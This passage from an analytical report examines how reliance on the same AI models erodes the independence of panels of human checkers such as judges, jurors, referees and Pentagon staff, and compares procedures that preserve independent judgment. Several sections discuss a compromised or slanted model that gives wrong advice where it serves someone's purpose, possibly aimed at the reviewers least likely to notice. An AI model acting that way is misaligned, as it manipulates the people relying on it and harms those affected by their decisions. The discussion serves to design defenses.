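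The original study also collected no human answers, so it can't show that people would have been more varied. The census avoids both problems because it counts identical words and has a human comparison, though only for very simple requests. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind exists, but they also found that changing the prompt made answers more varied, contrary to the original paper's conclusion that developers would have to change how they train models.

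Reviewers who look up background facts have another alternative, which is to search the web. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led from the University of Copenhagen, compared the two. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, with 200 differently worded prompts per topic. They split the answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. If a share pᵢ of the claims falls into group i, the diversity score is

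exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

which is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. Two claims that each appear half the time score 2, while a 90–10 split scores about 1.4.

Every model scored lower than the first 40 or so Google results for the same topics. The most varied model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, and the search results averaged at least 3,110, which is 18.7% more. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), says GPT-5 was at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but by these averages it was about 16% less varied. Models gave more varied answers when they were given web pages to draw on, and larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

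This comparison set forty web pages against one model asked in 200 ways. Few people read that many pages or ask a model in that many ways, and reviewers who all read only the top three search results would share sources too. A wider range of claims can also include more false ones. Because Wright and colleagues scored each model separately, their results don't show how much three models would cover together.

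Their results do show that newer models often give more varied answers, with diversity rising from one release to the next in three of the four families they tested. The census, however, compared models with one another and found that successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, while Claude's fifth generation became less so. Parikh found no overall trend after allowing for the difference between large models and their smaller, faster versions. Both results can hold because a model can offer a wider range of facts and still name the same favourites as other models.

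### How people use several advisors

Even if the models disagree, a person has to make sense of the disagreement. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people recruited online made predictions about strangers, such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They gave an initial answer, saw advice from one or more AI advisors, and then gave a final answer.

People with three advisors were more accurate than people with one, but having five didn't improve accuracy further. When the advisors largely agreed, people tended to follow them even when the advice was wrong. A single dissenting advisor weakened this tendency, but wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at judging which advice to trust.

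The advisors were simple prediction programs, not chatbots, though GPT-4o put their reasons into words. Each program was right on exactly 35 of 50 test cases. Tsuchiya and Baba chose programs that differed on individual cases, so people probably saw more disagreement than they would from several popular chatbots. The programs were all trained on the same data, which may be one reason the fourth and fifth added nothing.

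Disagreement needn't mean that anything has gone wrong. Sasahara and colleagues, whose test for panels came up earlier, calculated how often independent advisors split, meaning that at least two take each side of a yes-or-no question. If each of K advisors is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance of a split is

1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that at most one advisor is right and that at most one is wrong. With 20 advisors who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but the user sees a split in about 61%. If each advisor is right only 70% of the time, a split is more likely than a correct majority with 14 or more advisors. This never happens if each is right at least 80% of the time.

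Users can judge how much to trust a majority by its margin. If 14 independent advisors who are each right 70% of the time split eight to six, the odds that the majority is right are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. Six votes on each side cancel out, so the evidence is only as strong as if two advisors had voted and both had agreed. Sasahara and colleagues add that a system should still show a minority answer that points to a serious risk, even when it presents one combined answer. If two of twenty models' answers raise doubts about whether the inspector measured the right pier, the reviewer needs to see those doubts.

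Too little disagreement is a warning sign for the same reason. Independent advisors make their mistakes on different questions, so in a large group at least one will usually be wrong when others are right. If 20 advisors with 90% accuracy had errors that correlated at 0.39, in the all-or-nothing way assumed earlier, they would disagree in only about 37% of cases, compared with 61% if their errors were independent. Sasahara and colleagues propose testing for this kind of shortfall.

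Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 32% of the sentence pairs, and wrong in 9% of those cases. Independent models with the same average accuracy would have been unanimous on about 3% of the pairs if all the pairs had been equally hard. The Gradient Institute (2026) warns that someone supervising a group of AI agents would take such agreement as proof that the checks were working. People in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment relied too much on advisors who agreed, and models with correlated errors will agree more often than their accuracy justifies.

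Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because its answers may vary by chance but share the same tendency. If a model gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time, the majority of 21 attempts will be wrong about 83% of the time. A user can't tell from the split whether the majority is wrong, because a model that is right 60% of the time tends to split its answers in the same proportions.

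## How far officials, judges, analysts and jurors already share models

Errors that models share can harm a panel only if its members consult those models. Access means a member can open a model at work, use means they consult it, and reliance means they adopt its answer in place of their own. Most published figures measure access, some measure use, and hardly any measure reliance, even though the reliance rate had the largest effect on the panel's accuracy in the earlier voting example.

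Suppose 90% of a profession has access to one model and half of those people use it. These users consult it on a fifth of their cases and adopt its answer 80% of the time. The reliance rate is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.07. At that rate, the advisor in the voting example made the panel of eleven slightly more accurate. Readers can therefore infer very little about a profession's panels from a report that nearly everyone in it "has AI".

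### One model for three million people

On 9 December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its military and civilian staff can use commercial AI models for unclassified work. Until 31 August 2026, the site offered only a version of Google's Gemini, so for almost nine months everyone who used it was using one company's model. The Pentagon then added versions of ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok. By that time the site had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* (2026).

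It is less clear how often people used GenAI.mil. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying in June 2026 that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 users in December. The Pentagon counted only 1.7 million users in total at the end of August, so he probably meant people who had ever used the site, not daily users. Some may have logged in because they were ordered to. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes the message in which Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told every member to start using the site immediately and to make AI part of every working day.

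Most of the reported tasks are office work, such as writing job descriptions or drafting annual reports to Congress. Contracting is probably the main exception, because an officer who approves a purchase has to check it. According to DefenseScoop, Michael said that specialists still draw up lists of military targets "independent of AI", although AI can help choose when to strike. None of these figures measures how often people adopt a model's answer.

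Lopez officially announced that staff can now get "a first, second and third opinion". If the three models' errors correlate at 0.39, the average Kohli found among nine other models, staff who ask all three get the equivalent of about 1.7 independent opinions (3/(1 + 2 × 0.39)), and those who ask fewer get less.

A few purchasing decisions also determine which models all these people can consult. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had wanted the Pentagon to agree not to use them for autonomous weapons or surveillance. A judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the company's models were still missing from GenAI.mil when the other two were added.

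### Federal judges in the United States

Judges have more choice over which tools they use. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*) emailed a short survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active judges in four kinds of federal court. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

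Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* quotes Linna as saying that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had previously surveyed a random sample of federal judges about AI use. The choice of sample can greatly affect the results. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a National Center for State Courts survey in which every participating judge used generative AI, but the centre had picked judges known as early adopters.

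Even with a random sample, the judges who replied may differ from those who didn't. The margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way covers only chance variation in sampling. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had used AI, the true share in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with strong views about AI may well have been more willing to answer, or judges who use it may well have been less willing to admit it.

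Use was concentrated in a few products. LawNext, a news site about legal technology, reports that 38.4% of the judges had used the AI research tools in Westlaw, a legal database, and 28.6% had used ChatGPT, but only 0.9% had used Anthropic's Claude. Different products can run on the same model, so these figures may understate how much judges share models.

The judges used AI mostly for legal research (30% of them) and document review (15.5%). Only 4.5% said they used it to "inform decisions" and 1.8% to "make decisions". Even if every judge in those two groups adopted the AI's answer in every case, the average reliance rate would be far below 0.2, the rate at which the panel of eleven began to lose accuracy.

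Research can still influence a decision indirectly. If a research tool leaves out an important precedent, every judge who relies on it may miss the same argument. Some of this dependence is older than AI, because judges who searched Westlaw already shared a database.

A judge can also receive a model's research without using the model. Nearly 40% of the judges said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and some judges didn't know whether their staff did. One judge described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases the AI cited were fake. A clerk who checks the citations will easily catch an invented case, but will find it much harder to notice a real case that the AI left out.

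The biggest gap in the evidence is on appeals judges, who normally decide in panels of three. Jaitley and colleagues received replies from only six of the 51 they contacted, and warn against generalising from so few. If appeals judges were as likely as the whole group to have tried Westlaw's AI tools, and did so independently of one another, at least two members would have tried them in about 33% of panels. But only 15.2% of judges used any specialised legal AI tool weekly or daily. At that rate, about 6% of panels would have two or more regular users, who might be using different tools.

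### Pakistan's trial courts

A civilian deployment in Pakistan has much better records. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial judges, and tested it on 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, in 118 district courts. They randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive the chatbot and a course on using it for judicial work. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and a control group of 182 took the general course without the chatbot.

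JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. For each question, it searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes by keyword, then gives the model the ten best matching passages. Two judges who ask about the same point of law in similar words will get answers from the same model, based largely on the same passages. This is close to consulting a single advisor, although the answers link to their sources so that judges can check them.

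Judges with access to JudgeGPT used it steadily only if they were trained on it. In their first 40 weeks, judges who took the JudgeGPT course averaged nearly 60 logins and more than 200 prompts, while those who took the general course averaged about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts. Use still declined later. In March 2025, 692 of 1,326 registered users logged in at least once, but in May 2026 only 234 of 1,531 did. Some may have moved to newer chatbots, but JudgeGPT's records can't show that.

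In a survey about three months after the courses, 55% of the control judges who replied said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Being assigned JudgeGPT and its course raised that share by 13 percentage points. The trial therefore compares judges who had JudgeGPT with judges many of whom used another chatbot.

#### More cases resolved

The main result is that courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. Official statistics cover whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues calculated what share of each district's judges had received JudgeGPT and its course in March 2024. They then compared changes in the number of cases resolved up to the end of that year:

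additional cases per year = 9,239 × share of judges trained

In the median district, the share was about 20%, which implies 1,848 more cases, or 6.3% of the average of 29,200.

This comparison doesn't use the control group, whose course began only in February 2025, after the statistics end. The share of trained judges in a district depends on how many volunteered as well as on the random assignment. Districts with more trained judges looked similar to the others beforehand, which is reassuring. But the number of cases resolved nationally rose by half between 2023 and 2024, from 3.3 million to nearly 5 million, so the researchers had to find a 6% effect within a much larger change that may have had little to do with AI.

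Other figures in the paper also make the estimate hard to accept. It implies that each trained judge resolved about 38 more cases a month, a third more than before. Yet in the first six months, the average registered user sent only about 27 prompts a month, so each prompt would have to account for more than one additional case. The summary statistics also list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, which can't exceed 1. If the calculation used those values, the 6.3% figure doesn't mean what it appears to mean. JudgeGPT may well have saved judges time, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

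Appeals fell by about 0.17 per 1,000 resolved cases at median exposure, from an average of 19.4, but the evidence for any fall is weak (p = 0.08). Mehmood and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the courses. It chose the later opinion 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and its course and 42% of the time for the control group, but this difference is also statistically uncertain.

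Appeal rates are a doubtful measure of the quality of rulings when the judges who hear appeals share an AI advisor with the judges they review. Other judges within the trial-court system hear these appeals, and some of them also have JudgeGPT. The study assigned accounts to about 44% of Pakistan's trial judges. If senior and junior judges were equally likely to have an account, both the original judge and the appeal judge would have one in about 19% of appeals. If the same JudgeGPT answer led both to the same mistake, the appeal would fail, and litigants who expected this might not appeal. But monthly usage figures suggest that this is now rare. In May 2026, about 7.5% of trial judges were active users, so both judges would be active users in roughly 0.6% of appeals.

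#### What the judges asked

The researchers had a language model classify the judges' conversations. On average, a judge asked for an explanation of the law in 55% of conversations. In 17%, the judge had already decided everything important and gave the chatbot a task such as correcting the grammar of an order. In another 18%, the judge delegated something substantial, such as the reasoning or the whole opinion. In about 8%, the judge asked how to rule. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a family business and asked what the fate of the case should be.

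These shares are the closest available measure of reliance in any court, but they cover only what judges asked. A judge may ask how to rule and then reject the answer, or ask only for an explanation of the law and base a whole judgment on it. Matching the conversations to the final rulings would show how often judges followed the advice.

#### Whether the judges became more alike

The trial didn't measure how much judges differed from one another. The original plan listed "argument diversity" among the features of judgments to analyse, but Mehmood and colleagues report only readability and the number of legal arguments, neither of which measures whether different judges argue the same way.

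Their data could partly answer the question. They have more than 4,000 opinions by participating judges, from before and after the courses. A researcher could measure how widely judges' choices vary within each group, for example in which precedents they cite in bail cases. Some of that variation comes from differences between cases:

total variation = variation due to cases + variation due to judges

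Random assignment should give each group a similar mix of cases, so if total variation fell more among judges with JudgeGPT, that would suggest the judges themselves had become more alike. But the judges chose which opinions to submit, and they might have chosen differently after a course on AI.

For a narrower test, a researcher could use the chat logs to find pairs of judges who asked the chatbot nearly the same question, then check whether their opinions cite the same passages more often than the opinions of judges who faced that question without the chatbot.

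A better test would give every judge the same hypothetical case files, as Clancy and colleagues did with 16 offenders and 208 American judges. If all the judges in the first and third groups took part and their sentences for one offender followed a bell curve, the comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 15% fall in the standard deviation. Using several files would make the test more sensitive. Judges in the control group who use other chatbots would reduce the difference between the groups, so the test would probably understate the effect of AI as a whole.

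A fall in variation might be an improvement. Pakistani trial judges mostly decide separate cases, and unwanted differences between their rulings are unfair to the people they judge. To find out whether the judges had converged on better rulings or on the same mistakes, the researchers would need case files with answers that senior judges had agreed on beforehand. Reversals by higher courts would also help, but Mehmood and colleagues note that these may take several years.

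### Intelligence analysts

There is very little public evidence about intelligence analysts. The GenAI.mil figures are of little help, because the site is only for unclassified work and much of what analysts do is classified. According to DefenseScoop, Michael told his audience that every combatant command (the headquarters that run American military operations) now has access to AI. He gave no figures for analysts, and a headquarters having access doesn't show that analysts working on the same estimate consult the same model.

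The rules for American intelligence analysts do address the danger of everyone making the same mistake. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which Congress passed after the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons, requires a process for "alternative analysis", which means looking for other explanations of the same evidence. The agencies' common analytic standards also call for analysts to consider alternatives.

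These rules predate chatbots, and a team could follow them without gaining much independence. If the first team asks a model what might explain a set of satellite images, and the second asks the same model for other explanations, both depend on the possibilities it lists. To reduce this risk, an agency could have the second team write its own list before consulting a model, or record which models each team used so that later readers can tell whether two reports that agree drew on separate sources.

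### Jurors

Jurors are not supposed to use an AI advisor. The National Law Review explains that they must decide only on the evidence admitted at trial and the judge's instructions. A juror who asks a chatbot to explain "reasonable doubt" breaks that rule even if the answer is correct, because neither side's lawyers can see or challenge it.

The rule is hard to enforce because a court would have to find out which chatbot the juror used, what they asked, what it answered, and whether the answer affected the deliberations. According to the National Law Review, no court is known to have overturned a civil verdict because of a juror's AI use. Such use may be rare, or courts may rarely discover it.

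The documented cases don't show several jurors consulting the same model. Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026) describes a Georgia trial that stopped during jury selection in June because a prospective juror had allegedly researched the case and told others who were waiting to be questioned. The incident shows how what one person learns from a chatbot can reach people who never used one, but it isn't evidence that AI affected a verdict, since nobody had yet heard any evidence in the trial.

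Even if few jurors consult chatbots, many juries could be affected. If each of twelve jurors independently had a 5% chance of secretly consulting one, at least one juror would do so in 46% of juries, and two or more would in 12%. The 5% is illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the true rate. An anonymous survey of people who have just finished jury service could estimate it, though some would presumably not admit to breaking the rule.

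### Scientific referees

Referees for scientific conferences leave a much better record, because each one writes a report and gives a score. Abdulhai and colleagues' software classified 21% of reviews at one machine-learning conference as AI-written. This is direct evidence of AI use in a group whose members check the same work, but weaker evidence that they rely on AI for their judgments, since some may have reached their own verdict and used a model to write it up.

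If each paper had four referees and each referee independently had a 21% chance of submitting an AI-written review, about 61% of papers would get at least one such review, about 20% would get two or more, and 3% would get three or more. The last two figures would be higher if AI use were concentrated in certain subjects, because AI-written reviews would then tend to fall on the same papers.

The AI-written reviews scored papers 0.3 points higher on average, so a paper's average score would rise by less than 0.1 points if one of its four reviews were AI-written, and by 0.3 if all four were.

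The same kind of data could show whether two AI-written reviews of a paper agree more than two human ones, which Abdulhai and colleagues didn't measure. With four referees per paper and 21% AI use, a conference with 10,000 papers would have about 2,600 pairs of AI-written reviews of the same paper. Researchers could compare how closely the scores agree in those pairs, in human pairs, and in mixed pairs, and check whether AI-written reviews raise the same objections. They would need to compare papers of similar quality, because referees of any kind tend to agree about very weak papers.

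### Who judges the same case

A shared model does the most damage to independence where several people judge one case and someone combines their judgments.

| Checkers | How they judge | Evidence that they share a model |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors | Together, on one verdict | A few incidents; the rules forbid it |
| Appeals judges | Usually in panels, on one case | Six survey replies in the United States |
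| Scientific referees | Separately, on the same paper | About a fifth of reviews AI-written at one conference |
| Intelligence analysts | Often jointly, on one estimate | Almost none in public |
| Trial judges | Mostly alone, on separate cases | Regular use by about a fifth of US respondents; detailed records in Pakistan |
| Pentagon office staff | Mostly on separate tasks | 1.7 million users, with one model until August 2026 |

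The best-documented use of shared models is among people who mostly work on separate cases. They don't vote together, so sharing a model can't weaken a vote, and more consistency between them may be an improvement. Among groups that judge together, the referees are the only one with enough data to show large-scale use. People who work separately can still end up checking each other's work, as when one Pakistani judge hears an appeal from another's decision, or a Pentagon official approves a contract that a colleague drafted with the same model.

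## Which ways of consulting AI keep human judgments independent

Two Pakistani judges who handle the same case, one at trial and one on appeal, could each write down a provisional ruling before consulting JudgeGPT. They would still share an advisor, but their first judgments would not depend on it. On the third view of shared advice, most of the harm comes from how people use the advice, so a better procedure could prevent much of that harm.

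Usually, a person sees the AI's answer before making the final decision, an arrangement called AI-as-advisor. The alternatives differ in accuracy, staff time, and above all in what happens when the AI is wrong.

### A second person to break ties

In the hybrid confirmation tree, no person who judges a case sees the AI's answer. A person and an AI first judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

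*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this procedure with AI-as-advisor in ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Some were doctors looking for skin cancer or examining colonoscopies. Others judged whether videos were deepfakes, whether hotel reviews were genuine, or whether an offender would be rearrested. The researchers built the trees after the data had been collected, by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI.

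The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. The share of cases that needed the second person ranged from 22% for book reviews to 49% for hotel reviews.

The tree did better mainly because people with an advisor often ignored good advice. People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In the disagreements where the AI was right, advised people switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while the tie-breaker agreed with it 71% of the time.

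Having the AI explain its answers didn't change this much. In 16 comparisons with an AI that gave explanations, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two, and less accurate in three. Those three all came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. People who are barely more accurate than chance are little use as tie-breakers, and they would have done better there just by following the AI more often.

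The choice of tie-breaker also matters. In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without advice, the tree beat advice by 8 points for the weakest third of judges and by about 2 points for the strongest. With one of the strongest judges as tie-breaker, those gains rose to 17 and 5.6 points. With one of the weakest judges, the tree did slightly worse than advice. An institution could therefore give routine files to junior staff and keep its best people for disputes.

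The extra person adds work compared with a single advised reviewer, but the procedure still takes fewer human judgments than a panel. Berger, Analytis and colleagues found in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) that it needed 28–44% fewer than a three-person majority vote and was up to 10 points more accurate. Its advantage shrinks when people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If all their judgments are highly correlated, the tree can't be more accurate than both the vote and the AI alone.

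Unlike the people in these reconstructed trees, a real tie-breaker would also know there had been a dispute and might guess which side the AI took.

### When the AI is wrong

When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with an AI advisor and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer 47% of the time, while advised people who disagreed with it rejected it 80% of the time.

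These two rates measure different things. When there are only two possible answers, anyone who disagrees with a wrong AI is already right, so the advised person only has to keep their answer. The tie-breaker has to work out the answer themselves, and the cases an AI gets wrong seem to be hard for people too.

The tree still did better than advice on average because the AI was right 77% of the time. The tree's results were about 10.4 points better than advice on cases the AI got right and 11.9 points worse on cases the AI got wrong. With those differences, the tree does better overall whenever the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. But this counts every mistake equally. The tree's advantage would disappear if mistakes on the cases the AI gets wrong did about three times as much harm as other mistakes.

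That is roughly the situation with a compromised model, which gives wrong answers where they serve someone's purpose. The tree gives the AI a full vote on every case. In the bridge example, suppose the AI recommends demolition and each reviewer is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. For the advised reviewer, the calculation uses the rates at which people in the ten datasets gave up their own answer (34% when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong).

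| Who decides | A justified demolition goes ahead (AI right) | An unjustified one goes ahead (AI slanted) |
|---|---|---|
| One unaided reviewer | 70% | 30% |
| One advised reviewer | 80% | 44% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 91% | 51% |
| Two unaided reviewers, who must both approve | 49% | 9% |
| Three unaided reviewers, who must all approve | 34% | 3% |

The tree performs best in the middle column and worst in the last one. It requires several unaided people to agree and excludes the AI from the vote, so a slanted model can't help a bad demolition get approved. But more than half of the justified demolitions stall. An institution can accept that when waiting does little harm and the decision is irreversible, especially if stalled files go to a larger panel instead of being refused. The rule would be dangerous in an emergency ward, where doing nothing can kill the patient.

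The last column is also optimistic, because people make some of the same errors. If the inspector measured the wrong pier, two unaided reviewers may both approve because they relied on that measurement.

For irreversible decisions, one compromise is to let the AI delay an approval but never supply one. For example, two people might have to approve a bridge demolition without AI help, and an objection from the AI would send the file for another look. A biased model could then waste people's time but couldn't get the bridge demolished.

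### Judging before seeing advice

The easiest change is to have everyone record a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. They can revise it afterwards, but the first version is kept. People in the deepfake and rearrest datasets worked this way.

People who form their own judgment before consulting an AI can still take its bad advice. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared physicians who saw an AI's input after making a diagnosis with physicians who used it while working one out. The AI helped most with the rarest diseases, where physicians did worst on their own, but some physicians replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

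How much a panel loses depends on how often that happens. Suppose the eleven bridge reviewers vote privately, see advice that is right 85% of the time, and then revise their votes at the rates from the ten datasets. The final majority is right 94% of the time, compared with 92% without AI and 86% when reviewers adopt the advice 60% of the time regardless of its quality. On files where the advice is wrong, the majority is right 66% of the time, compared with 6% in the earlier example and 92% for an unaided panel.

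People who consult chatbots may judge less independently than these revision rates suggest. Most of the AI systems in the ten datasets were specialised programs. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, which used ChatGPT, people followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time.

The recorded votes are useful even if people revise too readily, because they show what the panel thought before it saw the advice. The institution could send back every file on which the majority changed sides. At the rates above, that would be about 10% of files, and the panel's first decision would have been right in roughly 40% of them.

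Reviewers who know that advice is coming might put less thought into their first vote. One precaution is to withhold the advice on some files, without saying which, and count the first vote on those files as final.

### Keeping some checkers unaided

A panel can also have some members work without the AI. If five of the eleven reviewers do so and the other six adopt the advisor's answer 60% of the time, the majority is right in 90% of cases, which recovers most of the accuracy lost relative to an unaided panel. But when the advice is wrong, the majority is right only 41% of the time, because the five unaided reviewers can't reliably outvote the other six.

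Counting the unaided votes separately protects the panel much better. If a demolition needs a majority of the five unaided reviewers as well as a majority of the whole panel, an unjustified demolition passes at most 16% of the time when the model is slanted, instead of 94%. The five unaided reviewers would also block about one in six justified demolitions.

Panel members who don't use AI may also help those who do. *When two experts are better than one*, a theoretical paper about shareholder votes, shows that one expert's advice before a vote can make the result less well informed, while a second independent expert can have the opposite effect. When the second expert challenges the first, the voters start to investigate for themselves. On a panel, a colleague who has read the file without AI could challenge the AI's advice in the same way.

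Unaided review is hard to enforce because reviewers may consult a model on their phones. Even without consulting one, someone who has used a model for years may still be influenced by how it responds.

### Giving people different advice

An institution could vary the AI's advice from person to person instead of withholding it. Fügener and colleagues found that advice on photographs made people's choices converge. They also simulated personalised advice and report that it worked well for both individuals and crowds.

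Suppose five of the eleven bridge reviewers are specialists who are right 90% of the time on one kind of file, and the other six are right 55% of the time. Without AI, the majority is right 95% of the time. If all eleven consult the usual advisor (right 85% of the time, with a reliance rate of 0.6), the majority's accuracy falls to 86%, partly because the specialists are taking advice from a less accurate source. If only the six weaker reviewers see the advice, the majority is right 94% of the time, and each of those six improves from 55% to 73%.

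Such a system has to know who is good at what. Harvard SEAS's *AI Recommendations* describes an attempt by Buçinca, Gajos and Malaya to build an AI that adapts to how each user handles advice. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, the AI chooses what kind of help to show based on the user's skill, how much they enjoy analytical thinking, and its own confidence. It is meant to stop individuals from relying too much on AI, and reducing that reliance might also make a group's errors less alike.

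Personalisation could make a compromised model more dangerous, though. If the model tracked each reviewer's strengths, it could give slanted advice only to the reviewers least likely to notice.

Another option is to have one model write as several characters. Doshi and Hauser found that AI ideas made people's stories more alike, but all of those ideas came from the same prompt. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, ran a new experiment with more varied ideas. They had a model invent ten personas with different cultures, interests and styles of thinking, and GPT-4o then wrote 30 plots as each persona. On a 0–100 similarity scale, plots by different personas averaged 83, compared with 87 for plots by the same persona and 91 for plots from the original prompt.

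Ninety-seven people then wrote stories, and about two-thirds of them had access to plots from this pool. The stories by people with access were no more alike than those by people without AI. Similarity was 0.49 points lower with one idea and 0.36 points lower with up to five, and neither difference was statistically significant. The sample was small, but the data are hard to reconcile with increases as large as those Doshi and Hauser found.

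The experiment had no group that received ordinary AI ideas, so the comparison is between two experiments with different writers and different models. Something other than the personas may explain part of the difference.

For checkers, personas seem most promising as a source of questions, since a model writing as an accountant would probably raise different points from one writing as an engineer. They should do less to reduce shared errors. A new character doesn't give the model new facts, so if the model misreads the load figures, Carlos will probably misread them too. In the study of published debates, having one model write as different people raised the share of unique reasons only to 18%.

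### Counting the AI as one member of the crowd

In the approaches above, people hear the AI's answer or the AI interrupts their decision at a fixed point. In a mixed crowd, people and models answer separately, and a formula combines their answers.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined about 40,000 diagnoses from physicians with answers from five language models on 2,133 written medical cases. Each physician or model could list several diagnoses, and the formula for combining them gave more weight to diagnoses near the top of a list and to more accurate sources. Mixed groups did better than physicians alone or models alone.

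Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, yet combining a model's diagnoses with even one physician's improved accuracy. When a model didn't list the correct diagnosis, a single physician had listed it in 30–38% of cases, depending on the model, and a group of five physicians had listed it in 55–65%. Physicians and models also tended to make different wrong diagnoses, so correct diagnoses gained more support than wrong ones when their answers were combined. The cases came from a teaching platform whose editors may have favoured interesting ones, so Zöller and colleagues think the gains in ordinary practice would be smaller.

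People also added variety to judgments in a harder test. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked people and models whether news headlines were real or had been altered by swapping the groups they mentioned, such as men and women. On a scale where 0 means no association between judges' errors and 1 means judges always err together, people averaged 0.39 and models 0.86. Majority voting raised people's accuracy from 55% to 61% and models' from 61% to 65%. Groups that combined people with the strongest models beat groups of strong models alone.

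Averaging the models could even make a bias easier to detect. Only a minority of them showed a significant gender bias individually, but their average did, because averaging removed the variation between them and left the bias they shared.

These results come from models that are now old, and people have less to add to better ones. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that adding a neuroscientist improved every team of models at predicting the results of neuroscience studies, but the improvement was reliable only when the formula for combining predictions took confidence into account. They deliberately used models that weren't too far ahead of the experts, noting that a teammate who is never wrong gains nothing from being in a team.

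A bridge panel could give the AI one seat instead of letting it advise everyone. With ten unaided reviewers and an AI that is right 85% of the time, the majority is right in 94% of cases, and in 85% of those where the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a single vote undervalues it. The best weight for an independent voter who is right with probability p is proportional to

ln(p / (1 − p))

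which gives this AI about 3.5 times the weight of a reviewer. The panel is then right 97% of the time, compared with 95% when the same AI advises all eleven reviewers. When the AI is wrong, the panel is right 65% of the time, compared with 6%. The extra weight helps only if the AI is honest. Against a slanted model, a single vote is safer.

### An AI that helps run the discussion

An AI can also help a panel without having a view on the answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three strangers had to choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. Each member knew two facts about each candidate that the others didn't. Each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to share what it knew to find the best one.

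In two-thirds of the groups, a model followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when agreement seemed to come too early. It could not see the candidates' ratings, so it had no answer of its own to promote. Of the 46 groups without the model, 15 (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate. That rose to 26 of 46 (56.5%) when the model wrote to the whole group, and was the same when it wrote to each member privately.

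Groups in which the model addressed everyone revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without the model. The model therefore seems to have drawn on differences in what people know, which a shared advisor threatens.

Some of the gain may have come from holdouts joining two colleagues who were already right. Only unanimous groups could count as correct, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. Such a gain would matter less to a panel that decides by majority. The experiment also used a question with a clear answer and didn't compare the model with a trained human facilitator.

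A biased facilitator could still do harm, for example by encouraging only the members who favour demolition. Recording votes before the discussion would make the bias easier to detect.

### Europe's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act already requires separate human checks for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a wanted person's face out of a crowd. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

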